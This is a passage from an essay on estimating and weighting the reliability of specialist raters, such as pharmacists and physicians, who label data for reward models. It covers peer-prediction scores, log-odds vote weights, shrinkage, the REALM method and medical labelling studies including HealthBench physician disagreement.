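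| Prizes for | Error of the central estimate | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the expert panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two accuracy prizes worked about equally well for central estimates, though the prize based on outcomes did slightly better for full ranges. This suggests that developers can motivate careful work by promising to compare raters with a respected panel. The study compared conditions, not individual scores, so it does not show that reciprocal scores rank raters correctly.

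In a second study, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both teams also greatly underestimated deaths. Their median forecast for American deaths in 2020, with no change in policy, was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months.

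Reciprocal scoring also discourages raters from using what only they know. A forecaster who has found an important article should ignore it if the other group is unlikely to see it. Karger and colleagues propose using large groups to address this. If each member has a 10% chance of finding the article, a group of 50 misses it 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), but a panel of five specialists would miss it 59% of the time. In a survey after the policy study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

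### The rater who alone is right

The most serious objection to all these scores is that they can punish the rater a developer most needs. Suppose that five pharmacists judge a dose that is in fact unsafe. Four rely on an outdated limit and put the risk at 20%, while the fifth says 90%. If the proxy for each is the average of the other four, their scores are:

| | Proxy | Proxy score | True Brier score |
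|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 37.5% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| The fifth | 20% | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Lower is better on both scores, so the proxy reverses the order. One such case need not matter. If the pharmacists make their errors independently, the fifth will lose on some cases and gain on others, and the better raters should still get better scores over many cases. But if the four always use the outdated limit, the fifth loses on every case where the limit matters.

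The surrogate correction doesn't help, because it also assumes independent errors. The Bayesian truth serum can reward the fifth pharmacist, but only if the others don't expect anyone to disagree.

Paying raters by a proxy score or a reciprocal score makes the problem worse, because if the fifth pharmacist expects the others to say 20%, they have a reason to say 20% too. The developer would then lose both the only correct judgment and the evidence of who made it. As a precaution, the developer can ask each rater for their own belief and a prediction of what colleagues will say, and base peer-based pay only on the prediction. The developer can score the belief later if the correct answer becomes known.

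### Raters who coordinate

Raters may also all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they could also all say zero. If two of them say zero, the third gains nothing by doing the research.

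Some methods, such as the penalty in peer prediction, keep raters from gaining by always giving the same report, but raters can still coordinate on something that varies from case to case, such as an answer's length. They can do this without talking to each other, since it may be enough for each to report the first thing everyone notices about an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth, no method can guarantee honest reports if raters can coordinate on such side information. Witkowski and colleagues describe the evidence on how often people do this as mixed, though Liu and Chen cite experiments in which groups settled on dishonest strategies more often than honest ones.

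As with shared mistakes, the surest protection is to check some cases against the truth. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied settings such as courses where students grade one another's work and a teaching assistant can check a few grades. They compared a simple scheme, which rewards raters only for their results on the checked cases, with many schemes that combine checks with peer prediction. The simple scheme gave stronger guarantees of honest effort and needed fewer checks.

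Even so, checks can be an expensive way to motivate specialists. If careful reading costs a rater $50 worth of time and makes them 20 percentage points more likely to be right, and the developer checks one case in ten, the bonus for a correct answer on a checked case must be at least:

$50 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = $2,500

Raters who care about being right will work carefully for a smaller bonus. The developer could also check more cases, since checking half of them would lower the minimum bonus to $500.

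## Turning accuracy estimates into weights

Suppose a developer has estimated each pharmacist's accuracy from seed questions, late answers or patterns of agreement. When the pharmacists disagree about a new case, the developer has to decide how much each vote should count.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

For a yes-or-no question, the weights follow from Bayes' rule. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance, that each rater is equally accurate on both, and that the raters make their errors independently. If a rater with accuracy p says "yes", the odds of "yes" are multiplied by p ÷ (1 − p). If the rater says "no", the odds are divided by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each rater gets a weight:

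weight = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

The side with the larger total weight wins. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that no other way of combining the votes is right more often. A rater who guesses gets a weight of 0, and raters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39, 2.20 and 4.60.

If a rater with 90% accuracy disagrees with two raters with 70% accuracy, the total weights are 2.20 and 1.69, so the 90% rater overrules the other two and is right 62% of the time. An 80% rater has a weight of 1.39 and is overruled by the same pair, who are right 58% of the time. Weights proportional to accuracy would wrongly favor the pair in the first case, because 0.7 + 0.7 is more than 0.9.

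Weaker raters can still help stronger ones. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of two raters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the stronger raters alone. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. Under these weights, the two stronger raters decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

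Many different weights lead to the same decisions. With three raters, any weights that can't produce a tie amount to either a majority vote or following one rater. If the raters are 70%, 60% and 55% accurate, the best rule is to follow the 70% rater, but if the weakest improves to 65%, the best rule is a majority vote. A developer with three raters per case therefore needs to know only whether the best rater's weight exceeds the other two weights combined.

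The formula overcounts the evidence when raters share mistakes. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping raters whose errors are related and weighting each group as one rater. Suppose the two 70% raters learned from the same textbook and agree 95% of the time. When they agree, they are right 71% of the time, so their joint weight is 0.90 instead of 1.69. The 80% rater should now overrule them, though two independent 70% raters would still outweigh the 80% rater.

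### Why equal weights often win

In practice, the developer can only estimate each rater's accuracy. A rater who gets 9 of 10 seed questions right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. The corresponding weights run from 0.2, at which the rater should hardly count, to 6.0, at which they should overrule seven raters who are each 70% accurate. A rater who gets all ten right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which would give them an infinite weight.

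These errors can make weighting worse than a simple vote. Suppose three raters are 85%, 80% and 75% accurate. A majority vote is the best possible rule for them and is right 90% of the time. If the developer tests each rater on ten seed questions, there is a 32% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. If exactly one does, that rater's infinite weight decides every case, and accuracy falls to between 75% and 85%, depending on which rater it is.

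Forecasters have long known of the same problem with numerical estimates. They call it the forecast combination puzzle: a plain average often beats weights that should in theory be better. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain it by treating the weights themselves as uncertain. For two unbiased forecasts, with a weight w that the analyst estimates from separate data:

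variance of the combined forecast = variance with w at its average value + variance of w × variance of the difference between the forecasts

The last term is the error added by estimating the weight, and equal weights avoid it. Suppose two pharmacists estimate what percentage of patients will stop taking a drug, with independent errors whose standard deviations are 4 and 5 points. The best weight for the first pharmacist is 61%, which gives a variance of 9.8. Equal weights give 10.3, so even perfect weights would reduce the variance only slightly. If the developer estimates the weight from ten seeds, its standard error is roughly 15 percentage points, and the variance rises to about 10.7, which is higher than with equal weights.

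For two forecasts, weighting by estimated accuracy beats equal weighting when the estimated weight is typically closer to the best weight than equal weights are. Equal weights are 11 points from the best weight here, so the developer would need about 19 seeds just to do as well as equal weighting. If the raters were more alike, it would take more seeds to reach that point, and the possible gain would be smaller.

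Claeskens and colleagues also show that a combination with estimated weights can be worse than the best single forecast. They discuss advice from the economists Smith and Wallis, who studied the puzzle in 2009, to ignore correlations between forecasters when estimating weights, because estimating the correlations adds more noise. The advice is reasonable when the correlations are modest, but it would be a mistake to ignore the correlation between two raters who agree 95% of the time.

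Results in practice mostly match the theory. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, reports that more advanced methods, including weights based on past performance, have improved marginally on equal weights. The gains from Cooke's performance weights were also modest when measured by error size.

### Shrinking the weights

A developer can keep some of the benefit of weighting by making the weights less extreme. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that no single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. But if the developer knows how accuracy varies among raters of this kind, and a beta prior describes it, there is a best rule. It starts each rater with some imaginary right and wrong answers, as in the running record of late answers, and then calculates the weight:

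weight = ln((imaginary right + real right) ÷ (imaginary wrong + real wrong))

The table compares raw weights with two possible starting points:

| Right out of 10 | Raw weight | Starting from 1 right, 1 wrong | Starting from 16 right, 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 10 | Infinite | 2.40 | 1.87 |

Starting each rater's count at one right and one wrong answer assumes that a new rater is right half the time, and it pulls every weight towards zero. Starting at 16 right and 4 wrong, based on earlier raters, assumes that raters are usually about 80% accurate, and it pulls their weights towards one another. The choice can change the result when a rater who got 9 out of 10 right disagrees with two who each got 6 right. The rater with 9 right wins with raw weights or the one-and-one start, but loses with the 16-and-4 start,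 where the other two have a combined weight of 2.02 against 1.61. The 16-and-4 start is more sensible for licensed pharmacists, who have already been screened.

Berend and Kontorovich also simulated panels of five experts, comparing raw weights with a cautious rule that weights each expert by estimated accuracy minus one half. When they chose the experts' accuracies to make the cautious rule look as bad as possible, raw weights began to outperform it at about 13 test cases per expert. When accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, that took about 60. In that second simulation, weights with the correct starting point outperformed both at every number of test cases tried.

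Shrinking also works for separate topics. Suppose a pharmacist is 85% accurate overall but got only 4 of 8 seed questions about children's doses right. The raw weight for children's doses would be 0, which is harsh given only eight questions. Adding 17 right and 3 wrong answers to represent the pharmacist's overall record gives 21 right and 7 wrong, or a weight of 1.10, compared with an overall weight of 1.73. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same idea to leniency by shrinking the adjustments that put each rater's scores on a common scale in a reward model.

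### Selecting raters, weighting errors and routing cases

Giving equal votes to only the best raters is cruder than weighting all of them, but it saves money. In Shapley and Grofman's example, a majority vote among the two 90% raters and one of the 60% raters is right 91.8% of the time. That is less than one percentage point below the best weighting of all five, for three fifths of the cost. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out when a simple majority of the most competent members is the best rule.

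Selection is harder to justify with little data. Ten seed questions often fail to separate a 70% rater from an 80% one, and a developer who drops the wrong rater gets no more data to correct the mistake. Shrunken weights keep both raters, so the estimates can improve as more data comes in. I would therefore drop raters only if they clearly fail or the project can't afford to keep everyone.

Weights can also depend on which answer a rater gives. Pharmacists A and B from the first confusion matrix make different kinds of error, so each has two weights:

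| | Weight of "unsafe" | Weight of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| A (catches 90% of unsafe answers, clears 70% of safe ones) | ln(0.90 ÷ 0.30) = 1.10 | ln(0.70 ÷ 0.10) = 1.95 |
| B (catches 60% of unsafe answers, clears 95% of safe ones) | ln(0.60 ÷ 0.05) = 2.48 | ln(0.95 ÷ 0.40) = 0.87 |

B rarely calls a safe answer unsafe, so B's "unsafe" ratings deserve more than twice the weight of A's. A rarely misses an unsafe answer, so A's "safe" ratings deserve more weight than B's. If only 20% of answers are unsafe, the developer should also add ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.39, to the total for "unsafe". An "unsafe" from B then isn't enough to outweigh a "safe" from A. A developer who considers missing an unsafe answer much worse than flagging a safe one should flag the answer anyway, by lowering the probability required for a flag. This keeps the judgment of how bad a mistake would be separate from the estimate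 of which rater is right.

Estimates of these error rates that rest on little data need shrinking too, but the difference between A and B is large enough to be useful even if the estimates are rough.

If raters differ mainly by topic, sending each case to the rater who is best on that topic may work better than weighting several votes. Suppose one pharmacist is 90% accurate on cancer drugs and 70% on children's doses, and another is the reverse. If both judge every case, the best weights always favour the specialist, so the other vote never changes the label. Sending each case only to its specialist gives the same 90% accuracy with half as many judgements. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 method for preference data, by Barnett and colleagues, that picks the rater whose answer would be most valuable, assuming each rater's reliability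 is already known.

Routing requires the developer to recognise the topic before anyone has judged the case. It also removes the overlap between raters that reveals mistakes. A developer who routes cases should still send a random sample to several raters, including some outside their usual field, or the accuracy estimates used for routing will never be tested.

### Reliability inside the preference model

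Combining votes into one label before training discards how close the vote was, so a label with a 62% chance of being right counts as much as one with a 99% chance. Training on the probability avoids this. The developer can also keep each rater's vote and include the rater's reliability in the reward model's training.

Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring answer X to answer Y depends on the gap between their rewards:

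probability of preferring X = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

Hosseini and colleagues describe two ways to add a reliability for each rater. One multiplies the gap by the rater's trust value, so a less reliable rater behaves as if the answers were closer in quality. The other assumes that the rater reports the opposite preference some fixed share of the time. If X is the better answer, they predict:

| Reward gap | Standard model | Trust value of 0.5 | Opposite reported 20% of the time |
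|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 64% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 80% |

The trust value suits a specialist who struggles with close comparisons but recognises obvious errors. The fixed share suits a rater who clicks carelessly and so gets even obvious cases wrong. Both models use a single number per rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies using one number across all contexts as a limitation, for the same reason that one overall weight summarises a specialist poorly.

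Training can estimate the rewards and each rater's trust value together. Raters don't need to judge the same pairs, because the reward model learns from everyone and its predictions can be compared with each rater's choices. In Hosseini and colleagues' method, a rater's trust value rises if their choices match the current rewards, falls towards zero if they are unrelated, and becomes negative if they are consistently opposed. When the value is negative, training reverses that rater's preferences.

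As with the three-rater formula, reversing everything fits the votes equally well, so the method works only if reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations where they did, it found the correct direction about 99% of the time. But the method could be dangerous with specialists, because it could learn to reverse the judgments of the only pharmacist who doesn't rely on an outdated dose limit. A developer could prevent this by forbidding negative values and checking any rater with low trust against seed questions.

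*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) first uses a Dawid-Skene model to estimate the preferred answer and each rater's reliability, with ties as a third possible label. It then gives each pair of answers a training weight, which is higher if reliable raters agree. The weight never falls below half its maximum, so a pair that splits the raters evenly still has considerable influence. The paper reports better results than standard training, but its method assumes that each comparison has one true preference.

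### REALM

REALM, a method from April 2026, learns each rater's reliability while training the language model itself. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

probability of a label = reliability × model's probability for that label + (1 − reliability) ÷ number of possible labels

If a rater's reliability is near 1, training has to change the model's predictions to fit their labels, but if it is near 0, training can treat the labels as guesses. The method requires a record of who gave each label, but not of which labels are correct, and it works with one label per item.

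The team fine-tuned small language models with 80 million to 780 million parameters. On three datasets with real crowdsourced labels, REALM did better than every alternative in all 12 comparisons, outperforming the best one by an average of 2.9 percentage points. On one dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia talk pages, where every item kept all its labels, a model trained with REALM reached 93.5% accuracy. Training on Dawid-Skene labels gave 91.6%, on majority-vote labels 84.9%, and on the correct labels 96.3%.

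These tests favoured weighting because the team built each pool from the most and least accurate raters. REALM made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were about equally good. A group of qualified specialists may be more like the raters in that fourth dataset.

In simulations with known reliabilities, REALM ranked the raters well. With five or ten raters, the rank correlation between true and learned reliability was 0.82 to 1.00. The learned values were less dependable. On questions with three or more options, REALM gave raters who were right 90% of the time a reliability of 0.81 to 0.99, but it gave those who were right half the time a reliability of 0.33 to 0.82.

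On PIQA, a test with two options per question, it gave the 90% raters a reliability of only 0.28 to 0.44. Having only two options makes it hard to separate reliable raters from unreliable ones. The formula predicts that a rater will choose an option 75% of the time if the rater is perfectly reliable and the model gives that option a probability of 75%, but also if the rater's reliability is 0.5 and the model gives it a probability of 100%. With more options, the pattern of wrong answers can help to distinguish these cases.

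Even so, REALM greatly improved the model's accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-option questions. When two of the three simulated raters were right only 10% of the time, which made most of the labels wrong, the largest model scored 76% with REALM and 26% with ordinary training. REALM probably succeeded because the model already leaned towards the right answers before training. Developers can't count on that for the questions they hire specialists to answer. The result also depended on a setting that controls how fast reliability changes. For the middle-sized model, one value gave 42% accuracy and another gave 66%, and a developer would need some known answers to choose between them.

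This weakness matters because pairwise preferences and rubric marks usually have two options. REALM also trains on labels from a fixed list, not on preference pairs or free text. It seems better suited to tasks such as sorting cases into several levels of urgency. Even there, its reliabilities are safer to use for ranking raters than as estimates of their accuracy.

### When disagreement is not error

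All these methods assume that disagreement means somebody is wrong. Nitzan and Paroush derived their rule for people with "identical objectives" who differ only in their ability to find the best way to achieve them. But if one lawyer values a quick settlement and another values setting a precedent, neither has an error rate for judging which advice is better. A method that infers reliability from agreement will rate whoever shares the majority's priorities as more accurate and give them more weight.

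More data of the same kind may not solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Even if the types were known, someone would still have to choose whose values to follow.

Some raters may not have a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had judged the same or similar material more than once. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another rated two wordings of the same request, for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, at 100 and 0 for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that adding a reliability for each rater doesn't fix this, because it treats missing opinions, unclear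 questions and real differences in values as one kind of noise.

They also tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters. In a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so filtering by consistency, which sounds like a neutral standard, made the labels stricter.

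The finding shows that the choice of raters can change many labels, but not that the new labels are better. The study had no correct answers to compare them with, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the consistent half of raters changed 17 labels, but using only the inconsistent half changed 11. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy questions could therefore look less consistent than someone who reacts to the theme alone.

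Supporters of weighting can reply that developers should separate questions of fact from questions of value before weighting raters. Suppose two pharmacists disagree about whether a dose is "safe". The developer could ask each how likely the dose is to cause serious bleeding, and what risk would be acceptable for this patient. If both say 4%, but one would accept 5% and the other only 2%, they agree on the facts. Giving one more weight for accuracy would inadvertently settle a disagreement about values.

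I find this reply convincing for most specialist work, because many broad verdicts can be split this way. The developer can then apply accuracy weights to the 4%, which patient outcomes can eventually test, and openly choose whose view of acceptable risk to follow, such as the patient's, a professional body's or the average of a representative group. The split won't always be clean. Baig and colleagues, for example, relied on recorded discussions to tell their researchers' errors from differences in priorities. When a developer can't tell the two apart, it is safer to default to equal weights and record how the raters were divided.

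## Evidence from medical labeling

Medical images are useful for testing rater weighting because a biopsy, a blood test or a later scan sometimes shows which doctor was right. Doctors' judgments of a model's answers are rarely checked this way, so researchers know much less about which doctors judge answers well.

### Biopsies and panels as reference standards

A biopsy diagnosis depends on a pathologist's interpretation. In 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues had 115 American pathologists read 60 breast biopsies each and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), a result cited in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The study deliberately included many difficult biopsies, so the overall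 figure would be higher in ordinary practice. Still, before discussing the biopsies, the three specialists had all agreed on only 75% of them. In a 2017 follow-up, pathologists who saw the same atypia biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A developer who scores radiologists against one pathologist's report will therefore mark some correct radiologists wrong, mostly on borderline cases.

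Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina, from photographs. There is no biopsy to check their grades against, so Google's researchers had to build their reference standard from doctors' opinions. In 2016, Varun Gulshan and colleagues trained a program on about 128,000 images, each graded three to seven times by doctors from a pool of 54. They tested it against the majority vote of at least seven ophthalmologists, whom they had chosen partly because they graded repeated images consistently.

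Two years later, Jonathan Krause and colleagues replaced the vote with an adjudicated panel. Three retinal specialists graded each image separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. A majority vote of ophthalmologists missed 16% of the cases that the panel graded as moderate or worse disease. The vote and the panel differed most often because of a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A grader who sees a bulge that most others overlook will lose a vote, but can point to it in a discussion. The safety researchers in TASTE, whose discussions did not raise agreement, had nothing so definite to point to. Krause's team had no independent test to check the panel against, so the panel could still be wrong.

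Also in 2018, Melody Guan and colleagues used information about which doctor had given each grade. Their network had a separate output for each doctor. It learned to predict the grade each doctor would give any image, then how much weight to give each prediction. This cut the error on a five-step scale from about 24% to about 21%. The approach suits a stable team better than a changing pool of contractors, because the developer must retrain the model whenever a doctor joins or leaves (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*).

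Later researchers tried to predict which images would be disputed, so that a clinic could send them for a second opinion. A 2019 model ranked a disputed retinal image above an undisputed one 78% of the time. Others worked out how much an unstable reference standard can distort a test. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2021 article which calculated that if repeating the labelling would reproduce only 70% of the labels, a program's measured agreement could lie anywhere from 40% to 100%. With two possible labels, for example, a program that matches 70% of the first set will match all of the second if the labels that change are exactly the 30% it failed to match. If the labels that change are all ones it had matched, its agreement falls to 40%.

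### Testing weights on medical images

Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024), in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, tested many ways of weighting the same raters. In their data, 315 users of a phone app sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types. More than half of the users were medical students, and nearly two thirds had no experience in dermatology. About three quarters of the photographs were seed questions, and the app revealed the answer after each one. The rest came from 1,511 test images, each with 21 to 25 judgments. Biopsies had confirmed all the cancers, and the harmless lesions had been diagnosed by biopsy, microscopy, follow-up or expert consensus, so the test avoids the worst of the selective-biopsy problem.

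| Method | Test images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| One user, chosen at random | 56.9% |
| One dermatologist (average from an earlier study) | 74.7% |
| Simple vote of eight users | 74.9% |
| Simple vote of all users | 78.2% |
| The user with the best seed score | 78.0% |
| Simple vote of the seven users with the best seed scores | 80.3% |
| All users, weighted by seed accuracy | 79.6% |
| All users, weighted by their own confusion matrices | 79.0% |

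Most of the improvement came from counting more votes. Weighting by seed accuracy added 1.4 percentage points to the simple vote (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.3), and selecting the top seven added 2.1. Hasan and colleagues report a gain of 3 to 4 points from their best methods, but among methods that ignored how common each lesion type is, the best combination of selection and weighting gained only 2.3. They also compared group sizes on the test images themselves, so the gain for the best size is probably slightly too high.

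Weights equal to a user's accuracy and weights based on its logarithm gave different labels for only 0.5% of images. Using a confusion matrix for each user did no better than using a single accuracy figure, probably because seven lesion types require 42 probabilities per user. Relying on the top scorer alone matched the simple vote on overall accuracy but did badly on rare lesions, so its average accuracy across the seven types was 69.0%, compared with 78.2% for the vote.

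The conditions were good for weighting because seed questions were plentiful and came from the same collection as most of the test images. Users also varied widely in skill, with the middle half scoring between 28% and 57% on the seeds. Dermatologists on a panel would probably vary less, so weighting would correct less, but each weight matters more when there are only three votes.

Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, used the same app but counted an opinion only if the user had been right on at least 80% of their last 50 clips with feedback. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate congestion in the lungs. The filter left 34,363 of 99,238 opinions, from 114 of 426 users. Only 53% of those 114 had medical experience, compared with 45% of all users, so the filter admitted many people whom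 a credential check would have excluded.

The filtered crowd matched the reference standard on 87.9% of the 198 test clips. Six ultrasound experts averaged 85.0%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.15). But the reference standard was the majority vote of those same six experts, so each of them had helped to write the answers. When the team compared each expert with the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, against 87.4% for the crowd. The experts' votes had also supplied much of the feedback that trained the users. The study therefore shows that a crowd can learn to reproduce a panel's readings, including any mistakes the panel shares. It leaves open whether the crowd was better at finding congestion. (Both app studies have co-authors from Centaur Labs, the company that runs the app and sells its labels.)

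Equal votes also work well among professionals. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) pooled readings of lower-spine images by chiropractors and radiologists. Thirteen of them had read the same 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality. The researchers drew 250 groups at each of several sizes. In every group, a majority vote beat the average member on a measure that adds the share of abnormal X-rays caught to the share of normal ones cleared. Going from one reader to three produced most of the improvement. However, the share of abnormal X-rays caught did not reliably improve until groups had seven members, which should concern a developer who buys three opinions per answer to catch dangerous answers.

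Kurvers and colleagues gave every reader the same vote, but they cite experiments that suggest when weights would help. Groups of similarly skilled people tended to do better than their best member, while groups with large differences in skill did worse than theirs.

All these projects had a reference standard to test against. Bary and colleagues designed their 2025 method for a clinic that has no known answers and no record of its doctors' accuracy:

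1. Start every doctor with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one.
2. Show each new case to the two doctors who rank highest, usually on estimated accuracy.
3. Calculate the probability of each label, assuming that the doctors make their errors independently.
4. If no label is probable enough, ask the next doctor and recalculate.
5. After each case, use EM to re-estimate every doctor's accuracy from all the labels so far.

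Suppose a yes-or-no label must be at least 90% likely to be correct, and the first two doctors have estimated accuracies of 85% and 75%. If they agree, their label is 94% likely to be correct, and no more labels are needed. If they disagree, the first doctor's label is only 65% likely to be correct, so a third doctor labels the case.

On a set of tweets about the weather, this method needed an average of six raters per tweet to reach 88% accuracy, while a version that asked the same number of raters about every tweet needed 12. Nobody has yet shown such savings with doctors. Bary and colleagues lacked a large set of clinicians' labels with known answers, so they used crowd workers to label the tweets and some music clips, and six neural networks in place of doctors to label images of brain tumours. Shared mistakes are a particular danger with this method, because if two doctors agree on a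 wrong label, the case closes before another doctor can disagree. As with routing, the developer should therefore send a random sample of closed cases to more raters.

### What physicians disagree about in model answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores models' answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. To check the scoring, physicians also judged whether particular answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. They count one answer paired with one criterion as a case, which gives 29,511 cases, 94.1% of them with exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The analysis divides the variance in their judgments into three parts:

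| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged the case | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise, but it must also include real differences between answers. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another does not, their judgments still vary across the answers. A rough calculation can separate this variation from disagreement. Two physicians differ on about 22% of cases, and for yes-or-no judgments the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 61% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% leaves about 58 or 59 percentage points of disagreement over particular cases. The remaining 23 or so points of the 81.8% come from differences between answers on which the physicians agreed.

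The disputed cases were hard to predict. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passed, but only 4% to 7% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed about it. A model that used features such as answer length ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 78% for retinal images.

The quality of the question mattered more. In a separate process, physicians had tagged many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

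| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context and ambiguous wording together multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while a separate tag for insufficient context alone multiplied them by 1.56. Physicians probably imagine different patients when details are missing. If a question about a drug doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a frail one. A developer could remove some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, which is easier than working out whom to trust. But the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes would remain.

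Other projects have found similar disagreement. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan. Two reviewing physicians both accepted 93.6% of the revised criteria, but they agreed only 75.6% of the time when applying criteria to a model's answers (kappa 0.51). The lawyers and finance professionals in PRBench also agreed more on which criteria to accept than on how to apply them. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) compared two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 judgments. The groups often disagreed over answers that were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

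### Why the 2.4% does not show equal expertise

It is tempting to conclude from the 2.4% that physicians are interchangeable and that weighting them would be pointless. But the figure measures only level noise, or differences in leniency. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points around an average of 76%. Two physicians with the same pass rate can still differ greatly in accuracy. Take three invented physicians who each judge 100 cases, 77 of which in fact meet the criterion:

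| | Met cases marked "met" | Unmet cases marked "met" | Total marked "met" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician P | 74 | 3 | 77 | 94% |
| Physician Q | 64 | 13 | 77 | 74% |
| Physician R, who guesses | 59 | 18 | 77 | 64% |

All three pass 77% of cases, so physician identity would explain none of the variance in their judgments. The difference between an expert and someone who guesses would be counted under "everything else". Borgohain and Mariathas correctly describe the 2.4% as leniency, but they summarize this part of the analysis as "Individual differences small", which is true only of differences in leniency.

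They also found no sign that physicians disagree less within their own specialty. This is only weak evidence that specialty doesn't matter, because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician usually received, and they acknowledge that the test could have missed a real effect.

Calculating how often each physician in the HealthBench data disagrees with whoever judged the same case could give a first indication of differences in accuracy. Suppose P and Q each share cases with a colleague who is 84% accurate and also passes 77% of cases. If errors are independent, P would disagree with the colleague about 19% of the time and Q about 30%. The physicians averaged 327 judgments each, so each disagreement rate would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, and a difference this large would be detectable. As with other methods based on agreement, a physician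 who alone avoids a common mistake would look inaccurate.

A direct test needs seed questions to measure how often each physician catches an error and how often they flag a sound answer. These could be sound answers mixed with ones that contain a planted dangerous dose. Each physician would have to judge many of them because of case specificity. Some cases should also appear twice to separate occasion noise from lasting differences between physicians, which the HealthBench data cannot do because no physician judged the same case more than once.

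Comparisons would also be more precise if many physicians judged the same cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to the same 200 exam-style questions. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61, but all of them could see a reference answer, which probably raised their agreement. The published results are averages for the panel, so they don't show which physicians were more accurate.

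### AI graders compared with physicians

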